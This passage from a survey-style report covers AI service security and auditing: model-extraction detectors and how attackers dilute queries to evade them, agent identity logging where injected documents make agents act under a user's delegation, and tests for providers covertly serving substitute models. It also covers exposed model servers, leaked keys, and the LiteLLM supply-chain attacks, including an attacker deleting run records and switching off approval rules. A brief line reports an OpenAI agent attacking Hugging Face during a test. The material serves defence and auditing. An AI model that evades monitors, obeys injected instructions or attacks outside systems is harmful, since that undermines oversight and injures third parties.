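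In model extraction, an outsider without access to the model file copies a model's abilities by sending the service many questions and training another model on the answers. According to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026), Tramèr and colleagues first formalised the problem in 2016, when they copied simple models and small neural networks with a moderate number of queries. By 2024, researchers had recovered part of the weights of commercial language models this way.

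Each query in a model extraction attack may look innocent, so detectors look for patterns across many queries. PRADA (2019) checks whether the distances between one customer's queries follow a normal distribution, and SEAT (2021) looks for too many similar pairs. Both did well on images. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) tested them on text. In its original form, PRADA flagged 51.6% of ordinary customers and 49.0% of attackers, which is no better than chance. SEAT flagged 14.3% of ordinary customers and 15.0% of attackers.

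Their own detector converts each question into numbers that represent its meaning, then compares a batch of 1,500 new questions (X) with a batch of past ordinary ones (Y):

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

The function k measures how similar two questions are. If the batches come from the same mix of questions, similarity within each batch is about the same as similarity between batches, and the result is close to zero. The detector needs no examples of attacks, because it sets the threshold by comparing ordinary batches with each other and taking the score that 95% of those comparisons stay below.

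Liu and colleagues also adapted older methods to the same batches. The table shows the percentage of batches that each one flagged, averaged over fourteen pairings of attack and ordinary questions:

| Detector | No attack | 5% attack questions | 10% | 25% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3 | 59.0 | 93.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2 | 70.5 | 83.2 | 91.9 | 100.0 |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6 | 31.7 | 64.5 | 93.2 | 100.0 |
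| PRADA, adapted | 7.3 | 18.9 | 25.4 | 58.2 | 77.8 |

A service that receives a million questions a day would get about two false alerts from MMD and nearly 100 from the Mahalanobis method, though the latter catches slightly more of the most diluted attacks. Detection also depends on batch size. In a smaller test with batches of 100 questions, MMD caught only 1.2% of the batches in which 5% of the questions were attacks.

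An attacker can try to avoid detection by mixing in ordinary questions or spreading the work over many accounts, as in copying campaigns that providers have disclosed. The provider can pool traffic from several accounts into one batch, but an alert then doesn't identify the account responsible. In one test, attackers who chose less conspicuous questions cut the detection rate at the 5% level from 84% to 70%, but the accuracy of their copied model also fell, from 76% to 67%.

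The method depends on clean reference data. When 5% of the reference questions came from attackers, MMD flagged 63% of harmless batches but almost none of the batches in which 5% of the questions were attacks. If a provider keeps updating its baseline from live traffic, a slow attack could gradually become part of the baseline and go undetected.

These were offline tests, and the "ordinary" questions came largely from research datasets such as film reviews and news articles. Real customers change what they ask about. A customer that launches a medical product will suddenly send thousands of medical questions, which could look much like an attempt to copy the model's medical knowledge. The provider would need account details and payment records to tell the two apart.

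### Which agent did it, and for whom?

Facade doesn't work for service accounts or AI agents, since they have no meetings or managers. The log also may not show that an agent acted at all, which is a more basic problem.

Suppose the company lets the leave assistant file leave requests in the personnel system. If the assistant signs in with the employee's password, the log records only the employee. If it uses one token for everybody, the log records the assistant but not the person who asked. A better token would identify both, allow only leave requests for that employee, and expire within minutes.

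In comments to NIST, OpenID Foundation (2026) passes on members' reports of private equity firms whose AI assistants open email and files with partners' credentials. Insurers have agents that decide claims while signed in as human adjusters. If something goes wrong, investigators can't tell from the log whether the person or the agent did it. The practice also makes user and entity behavior analytics (UEBA) less effective. An agent may read hundreds of files at three in the morning, and the software will learn to treat this as normal for the employee's account, so a thief using the account can do the same without being flagged.

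Chains of agents make access harder to trace. In an example from *Auditable Agents* (2026), agent A gives a task to agent B, which uses another company's add-on to fetch sensitive data. The log records B's request but not that A started the task or how B came to use the add-on. The paper proposes measuring the share of actions for which an investigator can recover the whole chain. An auditor could run this test on a sample of actions.

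*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) sets out NIST's plan for a project on these problems. Systems would distinguish agents from people, link each agent to the user it acts for, and record its actions under its own identity. They would also track the prompts and data that influenced the agent. NIST wants to build on existing standards, such as OAuth for limited access tokens and SPIFFE for giving running programs a cryptographic identity. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) likewise recommends giving each agent its own identity and extending the systems companies already have.

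NIST's plan leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources, at least at first, and assistants that only look up documents, like the original leave assistant. One question in the plan is how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict which actions an agent will need. This may be the hardest question in the plan, because tight permissions can stop an agent from finishing its task, while loose ones increase what an injected instruction can make it do. The plan drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST intends to produce a practice guide with worked examples.

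*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proposes tying every logged action to the delegation that authorised it. An investigator could then list all the files an agent and its helpers accessed for one employee, and see whether any data left the company. But if a malicious document tricks the agent, the agent's actions still appear under the employee's delegation, so the investigator can't tell from the log whether the employee wanted them.

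Even good internal logs may not help an outside victim. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) points out that the victim can't see which account is behind the attack, and the agent's provider has the account records but no efficient way to find the right session among many. When an OpenAI agent attacked Hugging Face during a test, the source became clear only after the two companies connected their separate investigations.

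There are few measured results so far. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) surveys research on detecting failed or unsafe runs, including methods meant to locate the step where a run went wrong. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) addresses the simpler task of finding agents that staff have installed without permission. In its main test, with 12 agents and 9 harmless workloads, two sets of behavioural rules caught 9 and 10 of the agents, but each also flagged 4 of the harmless workloads. One of those was an ordinary software installation, and others were designed to imitate an agent's behaviour.

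The paper's own detector also identifies the AI service that a program contacts, and it found all 12 agents without a false alarm. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be as low as 74%. The detector can't recognise an agent that connects through an undeclared relay, and it isn't designed to detect misbehaviour by authorised agents.

### What monitoring costs in privacy

Employees may ask an assistant about an illness, a dispute with a manager or their rights if they resign. If the company records every prompt, some will stop asking, and anyone who breaks into the log can read what the others asked. Monitoring also leads companies to investigate innocent people. At ten investigations a day, the budget in Google's test, a company would carry out 3,650 a year, nearly all of them into staff who had done nothing wrong.

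Short retention limits how much a thief or a curious manager can read. The provider might delete the text of prompts after 30 days but keep the account names, times and data volumes for a year. But investigators who discover an intrusion months later could then see only which accounts were active, not what anyone asked. Deleting everything early would be riskier, and for high-risk systems it would generally conflict with the AI Act's six-month minimum once that applies.

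Aggregation means storing totals instead of individual actions. The z-score for the search-index account needs only one number a day. Facade doesn't read the contents of documents, although its records still reveal who works with whom. But some attacks are visible only in the text. Daily totals won't reveal an instruction hidden in a handbook, and the detector by Liu and colleagues has to process every question. It could delete the wording afterwards, but the numbers it keeps would still represent what the questions were about.

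Restricted review lets software scan everything, while people open only what an alert justifies. An analyst could first see the alert without the flagged person's name, and then need a colleague's approval to open the prompts. Google limits Facade's data to company systems, ignores private meetings and explains the method to staff. According to Kantchelian and colleagues, it also checks that certain groups of employees aren't flagged too often. Staff must trust the company to keep to such limits, but an outside auditor can test some of them. For example, the auditor could sample the prompts that analysts opened and check that each had an alert and an approval.

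## Measurements and surveys of services in use

Tests on a company's own logs, like Google's, are rare, so most measurements of AI services in use cover what outsiders can reach: public model files, servers that accept requests from anyone, leaked keys and responses from paid APIs. Evidence about what happens inside companies comes mainly from their own disclosures and from surveys.

### Malicious files on public model hubs

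The largest count comes from Protect AI, which sells a model scanner. Its *4M Models Scanned* reports that by 1 April 2025 the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories on Hugging Face and found 352,000 issues in 51,700 models. That is about 3.7% of models, if each has one repository. The scanner treats any ability to run code as unsafe, whatever the code does, so these models are risky but not necessarily malicious. In an earlier scan of over 400,000 models, Protect AI found 3,354 (0.8%) that could run code when loaded or used. The company has since added file formats and detection rules, so the higher share doesn't show that Hugging Face has become more dangerous.

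*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* found that Hugging Face labelled harmless Keras models "Unsafe" because they contained a small custom function. The site also labelled two harmful files in another format, Skops, "Safe", although none of the scanners could read that format.

The best recent count of malicious models comes from Ali and Case, who ran their ModelShield tool on 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026: 105,000 on Hugging Face, 30,000 on ModelScope and 10,000 on Kaggle. They confirmed 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600 there. At that rate, ModelScope's 30,000 models would have included about 12, so finding none is unlikely to be luck. Attackers and security researchers both concentrate on Hugging Face, the largest hub.

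Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware. Many of the rest are presumably tests or demonstrations, although they ran commands or opened connections that a model doesn't need. One of the two gave a remote attacker control of any computer that loaded it. It was presented as a language model that would need about 300 megabytes of weights, but the file was only 10 kilobytes. It had 108 downloads in three days before ModelShield flagged it, and none of the hub's own scanners had flagged it. The other collected information about the computer and sent it over the internet.

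Ali and Case continued scanning until 19 August and found another 105 malicious models among 224,164, again including two cases of real-world malware. These counts are probably too low, because ModelShield caught only five of the eight malicious models in the sample of 10,000 that they also ran through older scanners. An earlier scan by Zhao and colleagues, which Ali and Case cite, found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000, a third of the 2026 rate. The two teams used different tools and definitions, so the difference may not reflect a real increase.

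Some models also come with Python programs, which run only if the user switches on an option to trust them. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) examined about 45,000 repositories of this kind on five hubs. On Hugging Face, a malware scanner that looks for known patterns flagged 7% of them. But 83% of the matches came from a rule that recognises a file format for 3D drawings, and most of the others came from rules that look for signs of virtual machines. Another tool found weak coding in 7.7% of the repositories, but 78% of its findings concerned a single, mostly harmless type of statement. Either percentage would therefore be a very poor estimate of the share of dangerous models.

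### Servers that answer without a password

Ollama is a free program for running language models on one's own hardware. It normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet, and by default it has no sign-in of its own. Anyone who finds an exposed server may be able to use its model on the owner's hardware, and sometimes delete the model.

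Published counts of these servers differ more than tenfold. *Ollama Drama*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, reports 10,600 "high-confidence" instances. The similarly titled academic study *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) cites nearly 20,000 from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and 152,137 from an earlier study by Xu and colleagues. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with Censys, reports 175,108. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports 155,423, found through FOFA, a search engine similar to Shodan.

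| Source | Ollama servers | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| Censys | 10,600 | Instances the company could identify with high confidence |
| Shodan, cited by Elzer and colleagues | Nearly 20,000 | Entries in a search engine |
| Xu and colleagues | 152,137 | Every server seen at least once in 362 days |
| Hou and colleagues | 155,423 | Entries in a search engine on 20 April 2025 |
| SentinelLABS and Censys | 175,108 | Every server seen at least once in 293 days |

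Much of the gap comes from counting over time. In the SentinelLABS data, 36% of the servers appeared only once, while about 23,000 persistent ones accounted for 76% of all observations. Home internet connections can also change address, so one computer may appear as several servers in a count that runs for months. The number of servers an attacker could reach on a given day seems more likely to be in the low tens of thousands than 175,000. The count by Hou and colleagues is harder to explain because it also refers to a single date. A search engine may keep entries for servers that have gone offline, or cover networks that the others miss.

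Only some publicly visible servers answer requests without a password. Hou and colleagues tested this on random samples of servers running each type of software. Of 384 Ollama servers, 309 (80%) answered at least one request, compared with 10 of 362 (3%) for vLLM, which companies use for heavier workloads. Among the Ollama servers, 75% listed their models and 57% responded to a request to generate text. The study's total of 320,102 public "LLM services" also includes 24,531 servers for Jupyter, a general programming tool. The number of separate machines is lower than the total, because 6,206 of the entries under one web domain led to only two internet addresses.

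Elzer and colleagues set up four decoys, two in a commercial cloud and two at a university, to measure what happens to such servers. Between 29 June and 20 September 2026, the decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses, so a company that opens a server by mistake can expect strangers to find it. Most requests came from automated programs that checked which software and models were available. Others tried to misuse the models, read private files or install software for mining cryptocurrency. One address sent 63,690 requests, about a fifth of the total, so the number of requests is a poor measure of the number of attackers.

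AI applications often reach outside tools through servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live servers, of which 3,233 (41%) let anyone use their tools without signing in. Most of a random sample of these open servers were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data, but one, which its owner had meant for internal use, gave access to more than 5,000 customer records with names, email addresses and phone numbers.

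The same team tested 119 MCP servers that use OAuth, a common sign-in standard, and found at least one flaw in every one. The team had started with 1,118 candidates and removed duplicates and servers it could not test, including 316 behind strict company access controls. Better-protected servers were therefore more likely to be excluded, so the 100% failure rate probably doesn't hold for MCP servers in general.

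### Leaked keys and how long they work

Someone who steals a valid API key can use an AI service even if its server is not open. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, publishes the most widely quoted counts of them. It found 1,275,105 AI-related secrets that leaked in 2025, according to SC Media. These include keys for databases and other supporting software, which leaked far more often than keys for model providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. GitGuardian is the only source for this number. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) points out, about GitGuardian's count for the previous year, that such totals depend on what the detector recognises and how it treats duplicates, and that a detected key may no longer work.

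GitGuardian has also retested secrets of all kinds that it had confirmed as valid in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and over 64% in January 2026. These figures exclude any secret whose owner revoked it before GitGuardian's first check, so they overstate how long a newly leaked secret is likely to keep working. But they show that if a secret still works after the first weeks, its owner may never notice the leak.

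*Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) searched the landing pages of about 10 million websites for keys, using data from September 2025. It checked keys for 14 services by sending each service a harmless request. It found 1,037 keys for OpenAI, the only AI company among the 14. Of these, 181 (17%) still worked, and they appeared on 256 sites. Unverified counts can be too high by a factor of a thousand. For all 14 services together, only 1,748 of about 2 million candidates were valid, mainly because the detector mistook other long strings for GitHub keys.

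Working keys had been public for 12 months on average. This average also favours long-lived keys, because a one-month snapshot is much more likely to include a key that was public for two years than one that was public for a day. After Demir and colleagues notified the site owners, about half of the keys disappeared from the websites within two weeks. Many owners apparently hadn't known about the leak. Of the leaks in JavaScript files, 62% appeared only in the bundle that developers' tools had assembled for the live site, so an auditor should scan the published website as well as the source code. Owners also need to revoke leaked keys, because anyone who copied a key can still use it after it is removed from the page.

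### Does an API serve the model it advertises?

A provider could save money by serving a cheaper model, or a compressed version of the advertised one, while still charging full price. Researchers have developed statistical tests for such substitutions that need only the service's replies.

Gao and colleagues introduced one of the first, Model Equality Testing, in 2024. The auditor needs a copy of the advertised model, which limits the test to models whose weights are public:

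1. The auditor sends the same prompts to the API and to the local copy, and collects many answers from each.
2. Software compares the two batches of answers using MMD, the measure that Liu and colleagues use to compare batches of customers' questions. Here the similarity of two answers depends on how many positions in the text match.
3. If the distance is above a threshold, the service fails. The auditor sets the threshold so that only 5% of honest services would exceed it.

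An auditor who tests 20 honest services should therefore expect one of them to fail. The *power* of the test is the probability that it detects a service that has substituted another model. A test that ignored the answers and failed 5% of services at random would have a power of 5%.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the power was often not much better than that. When the researchers replaced smaller models with compressed versions, it stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%. The test did better on larger models when every answer came from a different model, but a provider can avoid that by substituting only some of the answers. With 20% substituted, the power fell to about 5%. The reason is in how the distance behaves. If a share ρ of the answers comes from the substitute, then

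MMD²(genuine, served) = ρ² × MMD²(genuine, substitute)

With ρ = 0.2, the squared distance is only 4% of its value under full substitution, so the auditor would have to pay for roughly 25 times as many answers to detect the substitution equally well.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes moving most of the work to the auditor's own computer. The auditor gets one answer from the API and many answers to the same prompt from a local copy of the model, scores them all, and notes where the API's answer ranks. With 99 local answers, an API answer from the same model is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. If the ranks over many prompts cluster at one end, the API's model differs in some way from the local copy.

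A difference between a service and the advertised model may come from compression, further training or hidden instructions as well as a complete swap. According to *API-TAIL* (2026), providers choose the temperature (how much chance enters the choice of each word), penalties for repetition, default system prompts and inference software, and usually don't document these choices. Any of them can make an honest service look fraudulent in a test that compares it with a single local set-up. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, for example, the distance between two copies of the same model was sometimes large even when one of them ran at a reputable provider.

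*API-TAIL* treats a range of settings as honest. It uses a local copy of the advertised model to calculate how likely that model would have been to write each word of the returned text, after allowing for temperature. Words that the model would almost never have chosen suggest that a different model wrote the text. The method is designed to catch providers that use a substitute model for only a small share of answers, which is the most profitable way to cheat without detection.

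*Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) tested a cheaper way to identify a model's family, using the number of tokens billed for a given text, and found that it failed. Model families split text into tokens differently, so the count might have revealed the family. The test used 30 texts and 24 pairs of models, with the threshold fixed on some of the pairs before it was tested on the others. A larger study was then cancelled because more data would not have fixed the problem. The result is useful to auditors who might otherwise buy a tool that relies on token counts.

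Even if a service fails one of the better tests, the auditor should ask the provider what settings it uses and repeat the test with them before making an accusation. If a model's weights are secret, customers have no local copy to compare the service with, so they would need the provider's help, for example through a zero-knowledge proof.

### Copying campaigns that Anthropic disclosed

Providers can see attacks on their own services that outsiders can't measure. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accuses three Chinese companies of using Claude's answers to train their own models. It reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

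| Company | Exchanges | How Anthropic says it identified the company |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Request metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, technical infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product plans |

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, and says the companies bought access through resellers that run large networks of accounts. One such network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place.

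On average, each account made only about 690 exchanges, which many ordinary customers would exceed. Checking one account at a time could easily miss the activity, so Anthropic looked for links between accounts. In the DeepSeek case, accounts sent identical traffic patterns at coordinated times and shared payment methods. Elsewhere, hundreds of accounts sent variations of one prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Anthropic also compared internet addresses and, in some cases, got confirmation from other companies that had seen the same activity. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

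None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations, and Fortune (2026) also presented them as allegations. Anthropic describes its evidence but doesn't reproduce the logs, so outsiders can't check the attribution or the counts. The company also competes with the three it named and uses the report to argue for limits on chip exports to China. The account may still be true, and its details about payment methods and timing are specific enough for a court or an auditor with access to the logs to check. The figures cover only the campaigns that Anthropic detected, so they don't measure what share of copying its monitoring catches or how many innocent customers it flagged.

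### What companies report in surveys

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026*, published on 29 July, is probably the most quoted survey on this subject. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviewed 3,558 people at 602 organisations in 16 countries about breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. According to Emerging Europe's *Policy without control*, 21% of the organisations had a security incident involving an AI model or application, and 92% of the organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for AI. In the previous edition (IBM, 2025), these figures were 13% and 97%.

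Every organisation in the study had suffered a breach, so the 21% is a share of breached organisations, not of all companies. If one company in ten had a breach in a given year and 21% of those breaches involved AI, about 2% of all companies would have had a breach involving AI. The researchers chose organisations by judgement, not at random, and acknowledge that the sample favours those with more mature security programmes. They draw a new sample each year, so a rise from 13% to 21% doesn't mean that the same companies had more incidents. IBM sells products for access control, which gives it an interest in the result, although Emerging Europe rightly notes that this doesn't make the data wrong.

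The 92% is evidence that missing access controls cause AI breaches only if the rate was lower among organisations that had no AI incident. Across the whole sample, 40% applied access controls to AI models and data, so 60% did not. If both questions measured the same thing, about half of the organisations without an AI incident would also have lacked these controls, which is still far below 92%. But the question behind the 92% was about "proper" controls, and someone whose company has just had a breach is unlikely to call its controls proper, even if they are no worse than a competitor's.

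Combining survey answers can also change how the results look. The share of organisations with no policy on AI governance fell from 41% to 35%, while the share still writing one rose from 22% to 33%. Combined, the share without a finished policy rose from 63% to 68%, which on its own looks like a decline in standards.

Figures on "shadow AI" (AI tools that staff use without approval) depend heavily on definitions. Emerging Europe reports that incidents involving shadow AI rose from 20% to 43%. The new figure is about twice the 21% reported for incidents involving an AI model or application, so the two questions must cover different events or different groups. IBM's 2025 summary also described the 20% as breaches "due to" shadow AI, which is narrower than "involving" it. If the question's wording changed in the same way, that may explain some of the increase.

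Some of the answers are still useful for planning an audit. Only 46% of the organisations said they secured the accounts of machines and agents in their AI workflows, and 29% said they regularly checked for unapproved AI tools. Respondents have more reason to exaggerate their controls than to deny having them, so the true shares may be lower. Joos (2026), in *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls*, reports that it made almost no difference whether a company used an open or a proprietary model.

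IBM's report also cites an independent survey of AI and security researchers by a team at the University of California, Berkeley. On average, respondents expected attackers to have the advantage over defenders in two years, but the two sides to be nearly even in ten. Of the 129 experts who opened the questionnaire, only 34 finished it, and those with strong views may have been more willing to do so. The survey also concerns expectations, so it can't show what companies do.

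Siddiq and colleagues read about 600 online discussions among developers about running code that comes with a model. Some developers refused to run it and instead copied the repository and edited the files by hand. Others complained that models failed to load or that hosting services blocked the code. These developers weren't answering a survey, so they weren't shaping their answers to please a researcher. But people mostly ask for help when something breaks, so developers who switched on the option to trust the code and loaded the model without trouble would have had little reason to post.

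## Case reports of breaches that crossed code, data and access

In 2026, attackers twice used stolen credentials to put malware into LiteLLM, a free gateway that connects applications to more than 100 language models. Gateways are attractive targets because they store API keys. LiteLLM and PyPI, the public repository for Python software, have published enough detail to follow both attacks almost minute by minute.

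### March 2026: an attack through a security scanner

The first attack began at another company, Aqua Security, which makes Trivy, a widely used program that searches software for known vulnerabilities. In late February, a criminal group called TeamPCP exploited a badly configured workflow in Trivy and stole an access token. Aqua replaced its credentials but missed some, as Otto reports in *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged* (2026). On 19 March, the group released a malicious version of Trivy through all of its distribution channels at once.

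LiteLLM ran Trivy in its build pipeline, the automated steps that test, scan and publish each release. In *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), Dholakia and Jaff, who run the company, describe three weaknesses: the pipeline didn't specify which version of Trivy to use, all its steps shared one environment, and that environment contained long-lived keys for publishing releases. When the malicious version of Trivy ran, it could read those keys.

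LiteLLM was following standard advice by scanning its software, but a scanner doesn't need a publishing key, and under least privilege it wouldn't have had one. LiteLLM had security certificates at the time, reportedly obtained through Delve, the start-up later accused of faking audit evidence. Even an honest auditor could have missed the problem if the audit didn't cover the build pipeline.

At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's pipeline. They uploaded 1.82.8 at 10:52, according to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*. Version 1.82.7 had malware in the gateway program. Coopersmith warned the same day in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added* (2026) that 1.82.8 also had a file that Python reads every time it starts, so the malware ran even if nobody used LiteLLM.

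The malware collected cloud credentials, database passwords, and the keys administrators use to log in to servers, and sent them to a domain that imitated LiteLLM's. The advisory *Two litellm versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (OSV, 2026) adds that the malware installed itself as a "System Telemetry Service" and contacted another server for instructions, so deleting the LiteLLM package was not enough to clean a machine.

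*Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* points out that LiteLLM's source code on GitHub stayed clean throughout. The malware was only in the packages on PyPI, so an auditor could have read all of the source code without finding it. Comparing a package with its source would have revealed the difference. LiteLLM later made this comparison for its releases from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 and found them all clean.

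Researchers at the company FutureSearch discovered the attack at 11:48, partly by luck, because a bug made the malware start more and more copies of itself until their system crashed. Without the bug, the malware might have stayed on PyPI much longer. At 12:44 the attackers flooded the public warning on GitHub with automated comments and used a stolen maintainer account to close it.

| Step | Check that existed | What failed | Record that remained |
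|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of Trivy's token | Aqua replaced its credentials | It missed some | The malicious Trivy release |
| Scan in LiteLLM's pipeline | The vulnerability scan itself | The scanner could change without notice and read publishing keys | Pipeline settings |
| Upload to PyPI | PyPI required a valid token | The attackers had one | Upload times, clean source code for comparison |
| Installation by users | Some had fixed the version | Others automatically took the newest | Build logs, the added startup file |
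| Public warning | Users could report malware | Attackers closed the warning on GitHub | 13 reports to PyPI |

### How long the March packages were available

Anyone investigating whether a company installed the malware needs to know when it was on PyPI. The published figures differ by more than two hours:

| Source | Time available | End time this implies, if it began at 10:39 UTC |
|---|---|---|
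| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | About 11:19 |
| Sonatype | At least two hours | 12:39 or later |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | 13:11 |
| Snyk | About three hours | About 13:38 |

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the most reliable figure, because PyPI runs the store and imposed the quarantine that stopped further installations. The figure in LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) can't be right, because it places the quarantine at 11:19, before anyone had reported the malware. PyPI received its first report at about 11:58, 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload.

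The estimate in Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* is consistent with PyPI's figure. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* puts the quarantine 27 minutes later than PyPI does, perhaps because Snyk gave the time it noticed the quarantine.

LiteLLM's update includes user-contributed scripts that search a company's build jobs for the two malicious versions. The scripts check only jobs that started by 12:44 UTC, but a build could have installed the malware until about 13:11. The written advice on the same page gives a safer window that ends at 16:00, by which time PyPI had deleted the packages. If a company reports that it was unaffected, an auditor should ask which hours it searched.

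### Who escaped, and why

Users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, or roughly 258,000 in 2 hours 32 minutes. PyPI concludes that 40% to 50% of installations automatically fetched the newest version. Most of the rest had pinned LiteLLM to an exact older version in their settings. These figures don't show how many companies were affected, because one automated build system can download a package many times a day.

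LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the gateway, was also unaffected because its components were pinned. PyPI recommends using a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every component, and warns that a common command, pip freeze, records versions but no hashes.

PyPI also suggests a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore any package published in the past few days. A three-day cooldown would have kept out the malicious packages in both LiteLLM attacks, since PyPI blocked them within hours. But a cooldown helps only if somebody else finds the malware during the wait. It also delays urgent security fixes, so some update tools skip the wait for those.

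Without a cooldown, users depend on how quickly other people react. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links the LiteLLM attack to a wider campaign that began with Trivy and reached another Python package, telnyx, on 27 March. PyPI quarantined telnyx automatically after trusted reporters flagged it, but the malicious versions stayed available for 3 hours 42 minutes, over an hour longer than LiteLLM's.

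### From stolen keys to training data

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It confirmed a security breach and said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the attack on LiteLLM (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

The extortion group Lapsus$ later claimed to have taken up to four terabytes from Mercor, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor didn't answer Nolan's questions about these claims, and it was unclear how Lapsus$ had obtained the data. Reports that the thieves also got customers' datasets and details of secret AI projects were unconfirmed.

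If those reports are true, a fault in one company's scanner led to the theft of AI laboratories' data from a supplier three steps away. A laboratory could have checked its own code and accounts thoroughly and found nothing wrong. Nolan describes only theft, but an intruder who can copy training data may also be able to change it. A customer would therefore have good reason to compare later deliveries with hashes from before 24 March, if the customer or Mercor had kept them.

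The number of other organisations that lost credentials is uncertain. Krebs (2026), in *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia*, cites an estimate by the security firm CloudSEK of more than 2,500. Another firm, Hudson Rock, examined a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen files and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains. These similar figures don't confirm each other if both firms worked from the same files.

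Both numbers come from reconstructing who was exposed. A company's name in a stolen file doesn't prove that anyone used its credentials, or even that they still worked. The summary of *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) says more cautiously that the malicious releases "may have exposed" the credentials.

Australian investigators estimate that TeamPCP compromised more than 1,000 organisations across a campaign that included the LiteLLM attack. CloudSEK's figure for the LiteLLM attack alone is higher, so the investigators must be counting something different, probably only organisations with stronger evidence of a break-in.

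On 26 August, police charged two men from Western Australia with 14 offences between them, as Martin reports in *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (2026). Police allege that both were principal members of TeamPCP. The charges don't establish who attacked LiteLLM.

### October 2026: a key that nobody revoked

The second attack traces back to 27 May, when somebody at LiteLLM published a settings file in a public GitHub repository. The file contained the master key to an experimental platform that LiteLLM used to run AI agents. Staff quickly noticed, overwrote the file and noted that the exposed keys needed to be revoked, but nobody revoked the master key. This account comes from *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), which LiteLLM's director of security, Oliver Jensen, co-wrote.

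Overwriting the file didn't affect any copies that outsiders had already made. On 10 October, 136 days later, an attacker used the master key to enter the platform. The platform's agents needed a GitHub token to propose changes to code. LiteLLM had used a token that belonged to the owner of its whole GitHub organisation, although it could have given the agents their own account with narrow permissions. The attacker took this token and gained control over all of LiteLLM's repositories. GitHub treats such tokens as having already passed two-factor sign-in, so it didn't require a second factor even for sensitive actions.

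Between 22:11 and 22:12 UTC, the attacker created temporary branches (separate working copies of the code) and ran workflows in them that stole two senior engineers' tokens. The attacker deleted the records of both runs minutes later, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). In March, LiteLLM had deleted about 6,000 old branches to make this kind of abuse harder, but this didn't stop the attacker, who could create new ones.

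The attacker had the owner's permissions for eleven days before the malicious release. Behaviour analytics might have caught this, because the attacker used the owner's token from an unfamiliar internet address, and two workflows ran and disappeared within minutes. An alert for every deleted run record would probably have produced few false alarms.

On 21 October the attacker tried to make the release pipeline take its code from a malicious repository, Berri-AI/litellm, instead of the real one, BerriAI/litellm. Strict approval rules blocked the change, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch the rules off.

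LiteLLM normally required an authorised engineer and a special account tied to a physical device in its office to publish a release. That week, it had relaxed the rule to publish more often, letting any two engineers start and approve one. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another, so in LiteLLM's records it would have looked as if two people had agreed.

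Wang points out that the old office-device rule might not have stopped the attack, because the owner's token could have removed it too. Wang also suggests that the attacker used separate tokens to avoid conspicuous entries in the audit log. Even so, the rule would have forced the attacker to take one more visible step.

The rest took less than three hours:

| Time on 21 October (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
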